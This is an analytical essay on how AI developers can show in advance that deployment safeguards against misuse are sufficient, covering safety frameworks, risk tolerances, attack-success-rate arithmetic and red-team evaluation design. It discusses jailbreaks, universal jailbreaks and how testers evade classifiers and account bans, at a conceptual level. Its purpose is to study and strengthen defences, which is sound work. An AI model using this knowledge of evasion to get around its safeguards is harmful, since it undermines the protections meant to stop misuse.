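# Proving in advance that AI deployment safeguards are sufficient

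## What has to be proved, and by when?

Large AI models can explain laboratory methods, write software and find flaws in it. Many people find these abilities useful, but past some level the same abilities could help a few people make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. The companies that develop the most capable models have mostly responded by promising to test new models for dangerous abilities and, if a model has them, to add safeguards that keep the remaining risk acceptable. Since the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have published such promises in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks.

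Much of the promise concerns models that nobody has built yet. Its value depends on what a company can show in advance about safeguards it has not yet had to rely on.

### Deployment measures

A deployment measure, or safeguard, is anything a developer does to stop users getting harmful help from a released model. Refusal training teaches the model to decline prohibited requests. Input and output classifiers are separate programs that check users' messages and the model's replies, and block whatever looks dangerous. Monitoring means searching usage records, by machine and by hand, for misuse that the other safeguards missed. Identity checks let the developer restrict the riskiest abilities to customers it has vetted. Account bans cut off users caught misusing the model.

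None of these measures protects against theft of the model. A model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and a thief who copies the file can run the model on other machines, where the classifiers and bans don't apply, and can train it to stop refusing requests. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore puts security in a separate category, containment measures, which includes isolated storage for the weights and programmes against disloyal insiders. Anyone who claims that deployment measures are sufficient is assuming that containment holds. The framework has another category, assurance processes, for evidence that a model will not cause harm of its own accord, which is a different problem from misuse by customers.

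### From a tolerable risk to a required safeguard

Most of the team behind that framework worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies on their risk management, and they modelled the framework on those used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It starts with a risk tolerance, the most risk a developer is willing to accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity of harm. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which Campos and colleagues convert to one per 114,155 years of continuous flying. They would prefer regulators to set the figure for AI as well. In early 2025 they found no AI developer that had stated its tolerance in such terms. They point out that a developer without a stated tolerance still has one, implied by the safeguards it chose, but outsiders can't tell what it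 is.

A tolerance is hard to use day to day because nobody can measure a model's "chance of a catastrophe this year". The framework therefore replaces it with two thresholds that people can measure. The capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as a score on a set of hacking tasks, at which stronger safeguards become necessary. The safeguard threshold is the standard that the deployment measures together must then meet. (In the risk-management literature, these are thresholds on a key risk indicator, KRI, and a key control indicator, KCI.) If the model reaches the capability threshold, the safeguards must meet the safeguard threshold so that the residual risk, the risk left over with safeguards in place, stays within the tolerance. If they cannot, development stops until they can.

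Campos and colleagues illustrate the rule with an example they label fictional. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, its developer must maintain a certain security level to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% per year. The safeguard in this example protects against theft, so an example for deployment measures has to be made up.

Suppose a developer planning a model called Heron adopts the same tolerance of less than a 1% chance per year that the model's users cause $500 million in damage. The developer's analysts write a step-by-step scenario in which a criminal group uses the model to find a flaw, build malware and get into a large company. A panel of experts judges that if a model could complete a particular list of hacking tasks, releasing it without safeguards would bring a 5% chance per year of such damage. That list becomes the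 capability threshold. To reduce the chance from 5% to 1%, the safeguards must keep at least four out of five groups from getting the help they need.

Groups will try to get around the safeguards with jailbreaks, inputs or procedures that make a model give help its safeguards are meant to block. Say a typical group gives up after 200 attempts and needs only one success. If each attempt works one time in a thousand, independently of the others, the chance that a group gets through is

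1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 0.18,

and the residual risk is about 5% × 0.18 = 0.9% per year. That is just inside the tolerance. The developer can now write down its safeguard threshold: an attack success rate, meaning the share of attempts that obtain prohibited help, of no more than 0.1%.

Heron then finishes training and completes the list of tasks. If testers find an attack success rate of 1% instead of 0.1%, about 87% of groups would get through, the residual risk would be about 4.3%, and the rule would require a stop.

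Although the numbers are invented, they show that fixing any two of the tolerance, the capability threshold and the safeguard threshold determines the third. Campos and colleagues add that good mitigations for the gravest risks are scarce, so in practice the safeguards are more or less given and the developer mainly chooses how capable a model to build. The calculation is also sensitive to its assumptions. If groups persisted for 400 attempts, Heron's residual risk would rise to about 1.6%, over the limit, even with the same safeguards. A universal jailbreak, which works on almost any prohibited request, would invalidate the assumption that attempts are independent, because once one group found it, all the others could use it.

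Anyone who wants to call Heron's safeguards sufficient has to show both that the named measures will hold the attack success rate to 0.1% and that 0.1% is low enough. A developer could argue rigorously for one of these claims without addressing the other.

### SaferAI's criterion for proof

Stelling, Murray and colleagues, in the 2026 version of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, turned this scheme into 65 criteria and graded the twelve companies' documents against them. The two papers share three authors, so the criteria are best read as one organisation's view of good practice, and Stelling and colleagues describe them as aspirational. Criterion 3.1.2.2 covers proof that deployment measures are sufficient to meet their thresholds. A sufficiency proof here means evidence and argument, given in advance, that named deployment measures will meet a stated safeguard threshold.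 It does not mean a mathematical proof.

To satisfy the criterion, a company must first justify its measures in advance. Stelling and colleagues give an example in parentheses, in which certain experiments show that a given amount of "rejection fine tuning" (further training in refusal) would bring the company to its target of 99.9% jailbreak resistance. The example includes a measure, an amount of it, a numerical target, and evidence connecting the amount to the target. A sentence like "we will train our models to refuse harmful requests" gives only the measure. A company could produce the missing evidence by training several copies of a current model on increasing amounts of refusal data, attacking each copy, and measuring how the attacks' success rate falls as the amount grows.

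Stelling and colleagues do not say, though, who attacks the model in the experiments, how many tries the attackers get or which model they attack. In Heron's case, the number of tries alone decided whether 99.9% was enough. A company that has no such justification but has some process for gathering the evidence earns partial credit.

The company's response must also be predictable, "leaving as little to discretion as possible". An outsider who has read the framework should be able to say what the company will do when a model crosses a capability threshold. Phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate", which Stelling and colleagues found at important decision points in most frameworks, make that impossible.

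Last, the company must decide in advance what will count as proof that the safeguards meet the threshold, and explain why that proof would be adequate. This is a separate step from setting the threshold itself. Heron's threshold is a 0.1% attack success rate. The required proof could be that outside testers make 3,000 independent attempts and none succeeds, which would put the true rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. The company would then have to explain why those testers are a fair substitute for real criminals. Without a rule fixed in advance, a developer whose testers succeeded five times could decide afterwards that five was acceptable.

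All this concerns whether the measures meet the threshold. Another criterion, 2.2.3, covers whether the threshold is strict enough to keep risk within the tolerance. There, Stelling and colleagues look for a stated level of confidence and possibly a safety margin. No company scored above 25% on criterion 3.1.2.2.

### Before what?

"In advance" could mean before the dangerous capability exists, before the model's release, or before anyone comes to harm. A developer's claim that it tested its safeguards in advance can be true in one of these senses and false in another.

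The wording of deployment criterion 3.1.2.2 leaves unclear which sense SaferAI intends. The matching criterion for containment measures requires the proof before the model crosses the capability threshold. The parenthesis about fine-tuning also suggests this deadline, since it describes what a quantity of training *would* achieve. It seems fair to infer that the deployment criterion sets the same deadline.

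**Before the capability exists**, a developer can already do some of the work. Campos and colleagues list the parts that do not need the finished model: modelling the risks, setting the tolerance, choosing both thresholds, and using scaling laws (regularities that relate a model's performance to its size and computing power) to forecast which thresholds the next model will cross. The developer can also build the safeguards and test them on its existing models. Safeguard red-teaming, in which people or automated systems try to defeat the safeguards under test conditions, does not always need a dangerous model, because a classifier can block or miss a question whether or not the model behind it could have answered it well. But nobody can yet attack the new model and its safeguards together, so the evidence is a forecast, and its value depends on how well results carry over from one model to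 the next. For containment, SaferAI accepts evidence that the measures are likely to meet the threshold, provided the company attaches confidence levels.

**Before release**, testers can work on the real model. They can measure what it can do without safeguards (the pre-mitigation model) and what people can still get out of it with them (the post-mitigation model). Red-teamers can record their attack success rate and the evasion cost, which is the time or money it takes to get prohibited requests answered. Researchers can run an uplift trial, which uses a safe stand-in for a harmful task to compare people who have the model with people who do not. Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of causing harm that comes from having the model, compared with other available tools. The developer can then assemble all this evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe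 enough in a stated setting. This evidence is far better than a forecast, but it arrives late. The dangerous model is already on the company's servers, where someone might steal it, and if the safeguards fail the test, the company has to build better ones with a finished product waiting.

**Before harm** is the loosest sense, and the one in which the evidence is most realistic. Once real customers are using the model, the developer can count how many jailbroken conversations get through each month, one of the indicators that Campos and colleagues propose. It can also study actual incidents in its logs and fix the problems it finds. But this evidence comes too late to inform the decision to release. It protects people only if the developer notices and fixes each failure before the user gets what he needs, because banning him afterwards doesn't remove instructions he has already saved.

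### The case for early proof

Testing before release gives better evidence than forecasting, but one reason to attempt proof earlier is that safeguards may not be ready in time. Stelling and colleagues say that capabilities may improve rapidly and unpredictably, perhaps before adequate safeguards exist. They cite a paper on robust optimisation in control engineering for this, presumably by mistake, though elsewhere they cite work on AI regulation for the similar point that dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. The argument needs only a weaker premise, that building and testing the safeguards takes longer than the time between the first clear sign of a capability and the planned release. Campos and colleagues say that crucial measures take a long time to put in place, but their example is containment. Training a classifier is a smaller job than securing a data centre, so the premise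 is little more than plausible for deployment measures.

Campos and colleagues want developers to prepare early because scaling laws allow them to see which thresholds are coming, while Stelling and colleagues want this because nobody can be sure what is coming. These reasons are in tension, but both can be partly right, since a forecast may get the general trend right and miss a particular skill. Still, the less predictable capabilities are, the more a developer needs to prepare early and the less it can trust what it has prepared. Campos and colleagues accept that developers must still check the forecasts by measurement during training.

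The second premise is that some harms cannot be undone. Older industries became safe largely by learning from accidents, which works only while the accidents are survivable and informative. An epidemic started with an AI model's help could do too much damage for developers to rely on learning from it. This premise seems to be the most secure part of the case, and it means that monitoring after release is not enough by itself, at least for biological weapons. It applies much less to harms such as online fraud, where each loss is small and a developer can learn from the early ones. How early the proof is needed should therefore depend on the kind of harm.

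A company close to a launch date also has a financial incentive to judge its safeguards sufficient. Campos and colleagues recommend doing most of the risk work before the final training run, partly to avoid that pressure. Writing down the test of sufficiency beforehand serves the same purpose as registering a clinical trial before seeing the results. It also makes agreement easier. *The current state of RSPs*, a post about responsible scaling policies (one company's name for safety frameworks), notes that people who disagree about when warning signs will appear may still agree on how to respond to them.

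However, advance rules do not remove all commercial pressure, and can shift it to the capability assessment. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026. One of its reasons, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, was that the old version gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a capability threshold, because costly mitigations or even a pause would follow. If that is right, the value of a strict safeguard threshold depends on how honestly the company assesses the capabilities that trigger it.

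These premises support somewhat different conclusions. The worry about speed is a reason to start building safeguards early, and the worry about irreversible harm is a reason to test them before release. Commercial pressure is a reason to commit to the standard before the results are in. None of them shows that the whole proof must be complete before the capability exists. A developer could address all three worries reasonably well by setting its thresholds and test in advance, trying its safeguards on earlier models, and running that test on the new model before releasing it. It would still miss the earliest deadline, because the decisive evidence would come after the model had crossed the capability threshold.

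### Safeguards for a model nobody has seen

Some people think it is too much to ask companies to specify safeguards for a model that does not exist yet. Stelling and colleagues grant that leaving the details for later may be pragmatic when the technology is so uncertain. Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls working on the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. One aim was to force companies to develop mitigations quickly, by having them say that it wasn't safe to train a model with certain capabilities until certain mitigations existed. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay on the same revision, reports that he now considers the strategy of specific advance commitments an error and prefers aspirational goals.

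Some of the reasons for that retreat have nothing to do with unseen models. According to GovAI, Anthropic's main justification was that a developer that slows down to put mitigations in place may fall behind competitors that do not. That may be a good reason not to promise to wait, but it does not affect whether a developer can know what its safeguards would have to achieve.

On that narrower question, the objection is partly right. Campos and colleagues separate how much mitigation a model needs from how to provide it. A developer can work out how much is needed before seeing the model, because the capability threshold already describes the model in the respect that matters. Heron's developer worked out the 0.1% figure from a list of hacking tasks and a tolerance before training anything. The objection does apply to how the mitigation is provided, because nobody can be sure that an amount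 of refusal training that worked on one model will work on its successor, or that the successor will not be dangerous in some way the scenario left out.

Campos and colleagues give an example of the latter. Analysts had assumed that models acquire dangerous knowledge in training. Then models became able to take in very long documents, and could help with knowledge they acquired while in use. A capability threshold based on what the model already knows would have missed this. Campos and colleagues propose to keep searching for unforeseen risks during training, and to revise the scenarios and both thresholds when one is found. This is sensible, but it gives some discretion back to the company, which under pressure can also describe a weakening as a revision. Publishing each change with its reasons, as Stelling and colleagues suggest, would at least let outsiders argue about whether the change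 was a weakening.

Waiting until the model is finished would not settle everything either. Campos and colleagues concede that current methods cannot rigorously show that meeting a safeguard threshold keeps risk within the tolerance, because nobody yet understands in enough detail how the harms would happen. Heron's developer had to get the 5% figure from a panel of experts, and would still need to do so after the model was finished.

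## How is a safeguard threshold set and measured?

The fictional developer of Heron had to meet an attack success rate of 0.1%, so its testers could find that it had failed. Most real developers have written their standards with words such as "sufficiently" and "strong". Such a standard cannot be used to prove that safeguards are sufficient, because no test result would clearly count against it. One way to check a standard's wording is to imagine that testers get past the safeguards five times in 3,000 attempts, and ask whether two informed readers would have to agree on whether the developer had met it.

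### The wordings in force

Anthropic's standard has become less specific over time. Early editions of its policy listed the controls required at each "AI Safety Level" (ASL). According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the 2024 edition replaced much of the detail of ASL-3, the level now used for its most capable models, with an overall deployment standard. Any generally available system still had to pass "intensive red-teaming". In version 3.4, in force since July 2026, the company promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, including classifiers at least as robust as its first set, Constitutional Classifiers.

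A developer could fail that test, because someone could run the same attacks on the old and new classifiers and compare the results. But Anthropic does not say which attacks or which measure of robustness it would use, and matching the old classifiers is reassuring only if they were good enough.

In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic says a developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably include a strong case that jailbreaks cannot "reliably, sustainably" get around the safeguards. For models that could help create new biological or chemical weapons, the argument must also cover well-funded teams. Anthropic expects to meet the standard for individuals and small teams but does not guarantee it. Its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide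 whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. Five successful jailbreaks in 3,000 attempts could pass or fail, depending on how they interpret "reliably".

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't state what probability of such harm is acceptable. The framework sets three targets for safeguards against malicious users. Robustness means that users can't get dangerous help even with jailbreaks, usage monitoring means that the company catches misuse in time, and trust-based access means that only people unlikely to cause severe harm get access to the capability. None of these targets includes a maximum acceptable number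 of failures.

In 2025, OpenAI had no standard for its higher "Critical" thresholds, only a promise to halt development until it had specified one. In September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and described the safeguards this required. If OpenAI had not specified these safeguards earlier, the standard came after the model it was meant to govern. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company is also replacing the framework. In November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI still framed the question as whether its combined protections "are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access".

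Google DeepMind and Meta have both described dangerous capability in terms of uplift, in passages METR quotes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Google DeepMind's first threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is uplift to people with low to medium resources that results in additional expected harm "at severe scale". This suggests a standard for safeguards, which is that the additional expected harm should be negligible once they are on. Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, so this is close to a risk tolerance, but it has no figures. Meta defined its high and moderate thresholds by how much uplift a model gives towards a threat scenario, also without a figure in the passage METR quotes.

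Those were the texts in force in December 2025, and Google has since revised its own. *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Google had added tracked tiers below its critical levels. The new tiers should give earlier warning of a dangerous capability, but earlier warning does not determine how well the safeguards must work once the capability arrives.

Loose wording can be defended. Anthropic says it can't yet specify which tests or mitigations future models will need, and that it found lists of controls "overly rigid". This is a better reason to leave the choice of safeguards open than to omit a limit on how often they may fail. Anthropic also accepts that developers may disagree about what makes a good argument, and would like third parties to judge. That could work, since courts apply "reasonable care" without a number and still rule against some defendants. But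 as long as the developer is the judge, it decides for itself what counts as a strong argument.

The law may also encourage vague frameworks. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, which gives developers a reason to write rules that are hard to break. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

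### Does xAI's number count?

Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies at 10% or less for quantitative safeguard thresholds (criterion 2.2.2.2). xAI's low score is surprising because it reportedly sets a maximum rate at which its models may answer restricted queries. In its comparison, METR also identifies xAI as one of two companies that rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks.

A maximum answer rate is a real limit, since testing could show that a model exceeds it. How much it proves depends on the queries. Suppose the limit were one answer in twenty. If the queries were undisguised requests, a model could pass and still fail against the first competent jailbreak. If they were jailbreak attempts, the limit would be very loose, because someone who made 50 independent attempts on a model at the limit would have a 92% chance of getting at least one answer. xAI also describes its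 thresholds as ones it "may utilize", which leaves it free not to. Its limit is therefore a quantitative threshold in the narrow sense, but to serve as a standard of sufficiency it would also need a stated level of attack, a firm commitment and a reason to think the permitted failures are tolerable.

### What to count

Developers have at least five units to choose from.

| Unit | What it measures | What it misses |
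|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of attempts that obtain prohibited help | How many attempts real attackers make, and how skilled they are |
| Classifier miss rate | Share of dangerous messages in a test set that a classifier lets through | The other safeguards, and attackers who adapt |
| Expert hours to a universal jailbreak | Time skilled testers need to find one | How cheaply others can then copy it |
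| Evasion cost | Time or money a user must spend to get prohibited requests answered | How much real attackers are willing to spend |
| Remaining uplift | How much the model, with its safeguards on, still raises a person's chance of causing harm | Effects too small or rare for a trial to detect |

The classifier miss rate is the easiest to measure, and a developer can measure it before having a dangerous model. Multiplying it by the rate at which the model answers dangerous requests gives the share that get past both safeguards, but only if the two fail independently. For example, if the classifier misses 1% of dangerous requests and the model answers 10% of all dangerous requests, the product is 0.1%, which is exactly Heron's threshold. But a disguise that gets a request past the classifier may well get it past the model too. In the worst case, the model answers everything the classifier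 misses, and the true rate is 1%.

The number of hours experts need to find a universal jailbreak measures a safeguard's resistance to the most damaging single failure. However, if testers search for 1,000 hours and find nothing, the developer learns only that this search would need more than 1,000 hours to succeed. The measure also needs a definition of "universal", because a jailbreak that works on nine out of ten prohibited requests may be nearly as dangerous as one that works on all of them.

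The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) bases its approach on the effort needed to evade safeguards. Its paper *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes a hypothetical developer that red-teams its safeguards, estimates how much effort a malicious user would need to evade them, and feeds the estimate into a model of real-world misuse. An advantage of measuring effort is that refusals, classifiers and bans can all contribute to one figure, since each takes the attacker time to get around. Where testing the safeguards together is impractical, AISI suggests testing them separately and combining the results. This raises the problem of independence again, because the same ten hours of work may overcome two obstacles that each take ten hours.

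Remaining uplift is the closest of the five to actual harm, but it depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI. OpenAI's biological and chemical threshold compares with the tools available in 2021. For new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If the comparison group could use anything on the market today, every careless release by a rival would reduce the measured uplift of everyone else's model, and a developer could meet its threshold without improving anything. A fixed date prevents that, but makes the comparison more artificial over time.

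The effort needed to evade deployment measures seems the best basis for their threshold, with occasional measurements of remaining uplift as a check. The average effort could be high even if a universal jailbreak exists, so the developer would need a separate limit on universal jailbreaks.

### A thousand attempts

An attack success rate is easy to misread because a small chance repeated often becomes a large one. Suppose a model resists 99.9% of attempts, the target that Stelling and colleagues use as an example. The chance that 1,000 independent attempts all fail is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

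1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63.

At 200 attempts, the number assumed for Heron, the chance was 18%. To keep it at 18% over 1,000 attempts, the developer would have to reduce the attack success rate to about 0.02%.

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the developer bans each account after 20 attempts, a user has only about a 2% chance of success per account. The bans raise the cost of evasion, because the attacker has to keep obtaining new accounts, but they leave the attack success rate at 0.1%. They therefore help the developer meet a threshold on evasion cost but not one on attack success rate.

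Real attempts are rarely independent, and correlation between them can raise or lower the risk. Suppose 1% of criminal groups know a technique that works one time in ten, and the other 99% know nothing that works. If every group tries equally often, the average attack success rate is again 0.1%. After 1,000 attempts each, nearly all the skilled groups have succeeded and none of the others has, so about 1% of groups get through, compared with 63% if the attempts were independent.

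Now suppose there are 50 such groups, each with a 1% chance of being skilled. If skilled groups keep their technique to themselves, on average half a group gets through. If they publish it and it works for everyone, there is a 40% chance that all 50 get through, for an average of about 20 groups. If every attempt were independent, the average would be about 32. A tester who reported only "0.1%" could be describing any of these situations. It would help to report successes by attacker and by technique, and whether one person's method worked for another. Attackers also learn from refusals, so their thousandth attempt may be better than their first.

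### The cost of blocking too much

A developer could achieve an attack success rate of zero by blocking every question about biology. A safeguard threshold therefore needs a second figure, the share of legitimate requests that the safeguards wrongly block.

Even a low wrongful block rate can affect many people. If a classifier receives a million legitimate biology questions and 100 malicious ones, wrongly blocks 0.5% of the legitimate questions, and catches 99% of the malicious ones, it will block 5,000 legitimate questions and 99 malicious ones. About 98% of the blocked requests are harmless. Developers can make most classifiers stricter by adjusting the score at which they block, but this usually blocks more students and researchers too. A miss rate therefore means little unless the developer also states the wrongful block rate at which it was measured. If a company tests its classifier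 on a strict setting but releases it on a lenient one, the test results don't apply to the released version.

A developer can reduce this burden by exempting trusted users. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) describes a 2024 plan to vet partners on their trustworthiness and the benefits of their work before adjusting safeguards for them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also has a section on trusted access. Exemptions let a developer be stricter with everyone else. But when a classifier is switched off for an account, the developer has to rely on vetting and monitoring instead, and needs a separate threshold for those.

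### Why the number must come from a tolerance

Whether a rate of 99.9% is strict enough depends on how much harm the failures would cause. At 1,000 independent attempts per group, Heron's residual risk would be 5% × 0.63, or about 3.2% per year, more than three times the tolerance. For a model that could help only with minor fraud, the same rate might be stricter than necessary.

Without a tolerance, a developer is likely to set its threshold at a round number or at whatever level its existing safeguards achieve. Anthropic's comparison with its first classifiers is close to the second approach. The comparison usefully stops protection from getting worse, but it cannot show that the first classifiers were adequate.

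Developers have offered little to justify the link between their thresholds and a risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, often because the company used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Their criterion for justifying the link (2.2.3) is part of risk analysis and evaluation, a category where the median company scored 17%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion in that category would score only 28%, compared with 75% if it did the same for risk governance.

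Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance may be easier because companies can borrow practices from other industries, while risk analysis for AI may need methods that are still being developed. This probably excuses some of the weak justifications but not the missing tolerances, since a company needs no new science to say what probability of catastrophe it would accept. It could then publish its best estimate of whether the safeguards meet that figure, state how uncertain the estimate is, and let others criticise the reasoning.

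### Standards relative to competitors

Even a clear risk tolerance does not settle whether it covers one developer or all developers combined. If ten developers each hold their own risk to 0.5% per year, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them contributes to a catastrophe is about 4.9% per year. Yet some companies allow competitors' risks to count in favour of their own releases.

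Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Its earlier policy committed it to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. OpenAI has a similar clause. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided overall risk does not increase.

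If a rival offers a model with the same hacking abilities as Heron's but no safeguards, a criminal group that Heron blocks can use the rival's model instead. Heron's strict safeguards then inconvenience its customers and prevent little crime. Anthropic adds that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

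Much of this depends on the word "unavoidably", but a rival's risk is partly a reaction to what other companies do, and the rival can use the same argument. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken collectively, with each company pointing to the others. A rival's model is also an imperfect substitute, since it may be worse at the one step a criminal group finds difficult, or the rival may ban the group next month. Developers also often know little about their competitors' safeguards, and Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will lack the information to tell which of its competitor scenarios applies.

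OpenAI's proviso about overall risk can be read in two ways. It could compare the risk before the rival's release with the risk after OpenAI relaxes its requirements. This reading would rule out most relaxations, because the rival has already raised the risk, and it is the only one of the two that protects the original standard. The proviso could also compare the risk just before and just after OpenAI acts, which would permit many relaxations because criminals already have the rival's model.

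Anthropic has put more restrictions on its clause. It still promises to analyse the absolute risk that remains after its mitigations, and to acknowledge when it thinks that risk is significant. When marginal risk plays a major role in a decision, the company must also explain how it compared itself with competitors and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Some of its relative commitments also raise standards. If every competitor with a similarly advanced model can make a strong case for safety, Anthropic promises to reduce risk at least as much as they do, and to delay its models until it does. This seems better than adjusting the threshold, because outsiders can see that the safeguards missed the absolute standard and that the company went ahead for another reason.

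A shared standard would remove much of the need for such clauses. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a proposal by OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, that companies prove their safeguards adequate each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. OpenAI argues that common rules would let companies keep developing more capable models without putting the more cautious ones at a disadvantage. But the proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds, and its criteria for crossing the first one focus on whether developers can monitor how their models work. A company could meet those criteria without an agreed limit on how often its customers get past the safeguards.

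## What does red-teaming of safeguards measure?

A threshold based on effort is useful only if someone can measure how much effort evasion takes. The direct way is to pay people to attack the safeguards, and to record their time and successes. The results show only what those people achieved against that version of the system in the hours they had. To claim more, for instance that fewer than one attempt in a thousand would succeed, a developer has to rely on the design of the exercise and on statistical inference.

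### From a requirement to a verdict

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) sets out five steps in order. First, the developer states what the safeguards must achieve. For example, it can turn a ban on malicious cyberattacks in its usage policy into a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying out such attacks with the model. It should also state which attackers it has in mind and what it is assuming. Heron's requirement of "an attack success rate of at most 0.1%" would need rewriting at this step because it doesn't specify whose attempts count.

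The developer then lists the safeguards it plans to use. AISI describes three kinds. System safeguards stop someone with access from getting harmful help, access safeguards keep dangerous people from getting access, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working as attacks change.

The third step is to gather evidence. Besides red-teaming, a developer can test its safeguards against a fixed collection of known attacks or use an AI system to generate new ones. AISI wants third parties either to gather some of the evidence or to assess what the developer has gathered. The fourth step is to plan further tests after release, since new jailbreaks keep appearing. The developer then decides whether the evidence and the plan together satisfy the requirement. AISI would like the developer to write down its reasons, ask outsiders to critique them, and publish a version without the sensitive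 parts.

### Requests, testers and grades

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through the details of a safety case for the hypothetical developer that AISI introduced in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. They consider an attacker with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

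Threat experts first write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the route to harm, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would need. The team that builds the safeguards must not see these requests, or it might tune the safeguards to them. Some requests may be too dangerous to show even to testers. The developer can substitute safer ones but must justify the substitution, for example by showing that it trained the safeguards just as thoroughly on the substitutes. Where there are many routes to harm, no set will cover them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest including tasks for which the safeguards should be especially easy to bypass, such as ones that closely resemble legitimate work. If testers can't complete those, they probably can't complete the others.

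The testers are contractors with a record of defeating safeguards, who get a flat wage and a bonus for success, and members of the public, who join a bug bounty and earn money only when they succeed. None of them should hold shares in the company, because a shareholder gains if the model passes. The developer drops contractors who do much worse than the rest, partly to stop them from getting bored. Testers also get at least the resources a novice would have, including a cash budget, other AI models, and whatever the developer plans to tell the public about its safeguards. They can attempt the requests in any order, so they can start with the easiest, which a real attacker usually can't do. Most of these choices make the testers stronger than the attackers they represent, so that the test errs towards overstating the risk.

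A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the pre-mitigation model would give. This comparison matters because a jailbreak can make the model's answers worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, reports that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one jailbreak and to 49% with another. A grader who recorded only whether the model refused would have counted both jailbreaks as complete successes.

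Testers can also learn from the grades. A tester who submits a wrong answer sees a low score and can try again, while a novice may not discover the mistake for weeks. In their main version, Clymer and colleagues allow repeated submissions, with a limit on how often, and regard the extra help as another way to err on the side of caution. Penalising wrong submissions would be more realistic, but only if the testers did not already know the answers.

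### The evasion-cost curve

For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues call this plot the safeguard evasion cost curve. It contains more information than a single success rate. In a made-up example with 20 requests, one tester fulfils none for 40 hours, then finds a universal jailbreak and fulfils all 20 in the next two hours. Another finds a new trick for each request and fulfils one every six hours.

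A criminal who needs all 20 answers would take 42 hours with the first tester's universal jailbreak and 120 hours with the other tester's separate tricks. A criminal who needs only three would take a little over 40 hours with the universal jailbreak but only 18 hours with the separate tricks. The time needed to evade the safeguards, and which tester found the more serious weakness, therefore depend on how many answers the attacker needs.

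The developer then combines the testers' curves and extrapolates beyond the hours anyone tested. This is a weak point, because a tester whose curve is flat at 100 hours might have found something at 110. Clymer and colleagues prefer to continue testing after release, perhaps through a permanent bounty, so that less of the curve has to be extrapolated.

### Why bans and patches need their own tests

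If the developer kept banning its testers, they would spend much of their time getting new accounts and little looking for jailbreaks, and the results would also become erratic. In the main evaluation, the developer therefore leaves the accounts open, tells testers when it would have banned them, and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. Experts adjust that figure for illegal methods, which the team can't use.

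Suppose a tester needs 30 hours to find a jailbreak in Heron and would have lost six accounts to bans along the way. If replacing each account takes five hours, evading the safeguards takes 60 hours in total. If criminals can buy an account in an hour, it takes 36. Half of the 60 hours comes from the ban test, so a developer that publishes only the total hides considerable uncertainty about bans. Testing jailbreaks and bans separately at least lets outsiders replace the developer's estimate of the time bans add with their own.

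Red-teaming can underestimate the benefit of patching, meaning the repair of jailbreaks after the developer learns of them, because a tester can work through requests faster than a real attacker would. Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that updates its safeguards every 24 hours. An attacker in the middle of a months-long project may have use for only a few answers a day, so a patch could arrive before he gets the rest. A tester who finds the same universal jailbreak could finish the whole set of requests in an afternoon, before a patch arrives. The remedy is to patch during the test either every 24 hours or after a tester has fulfilled as many requests as an attacker could use in a day (three in their example), whichever comes first.

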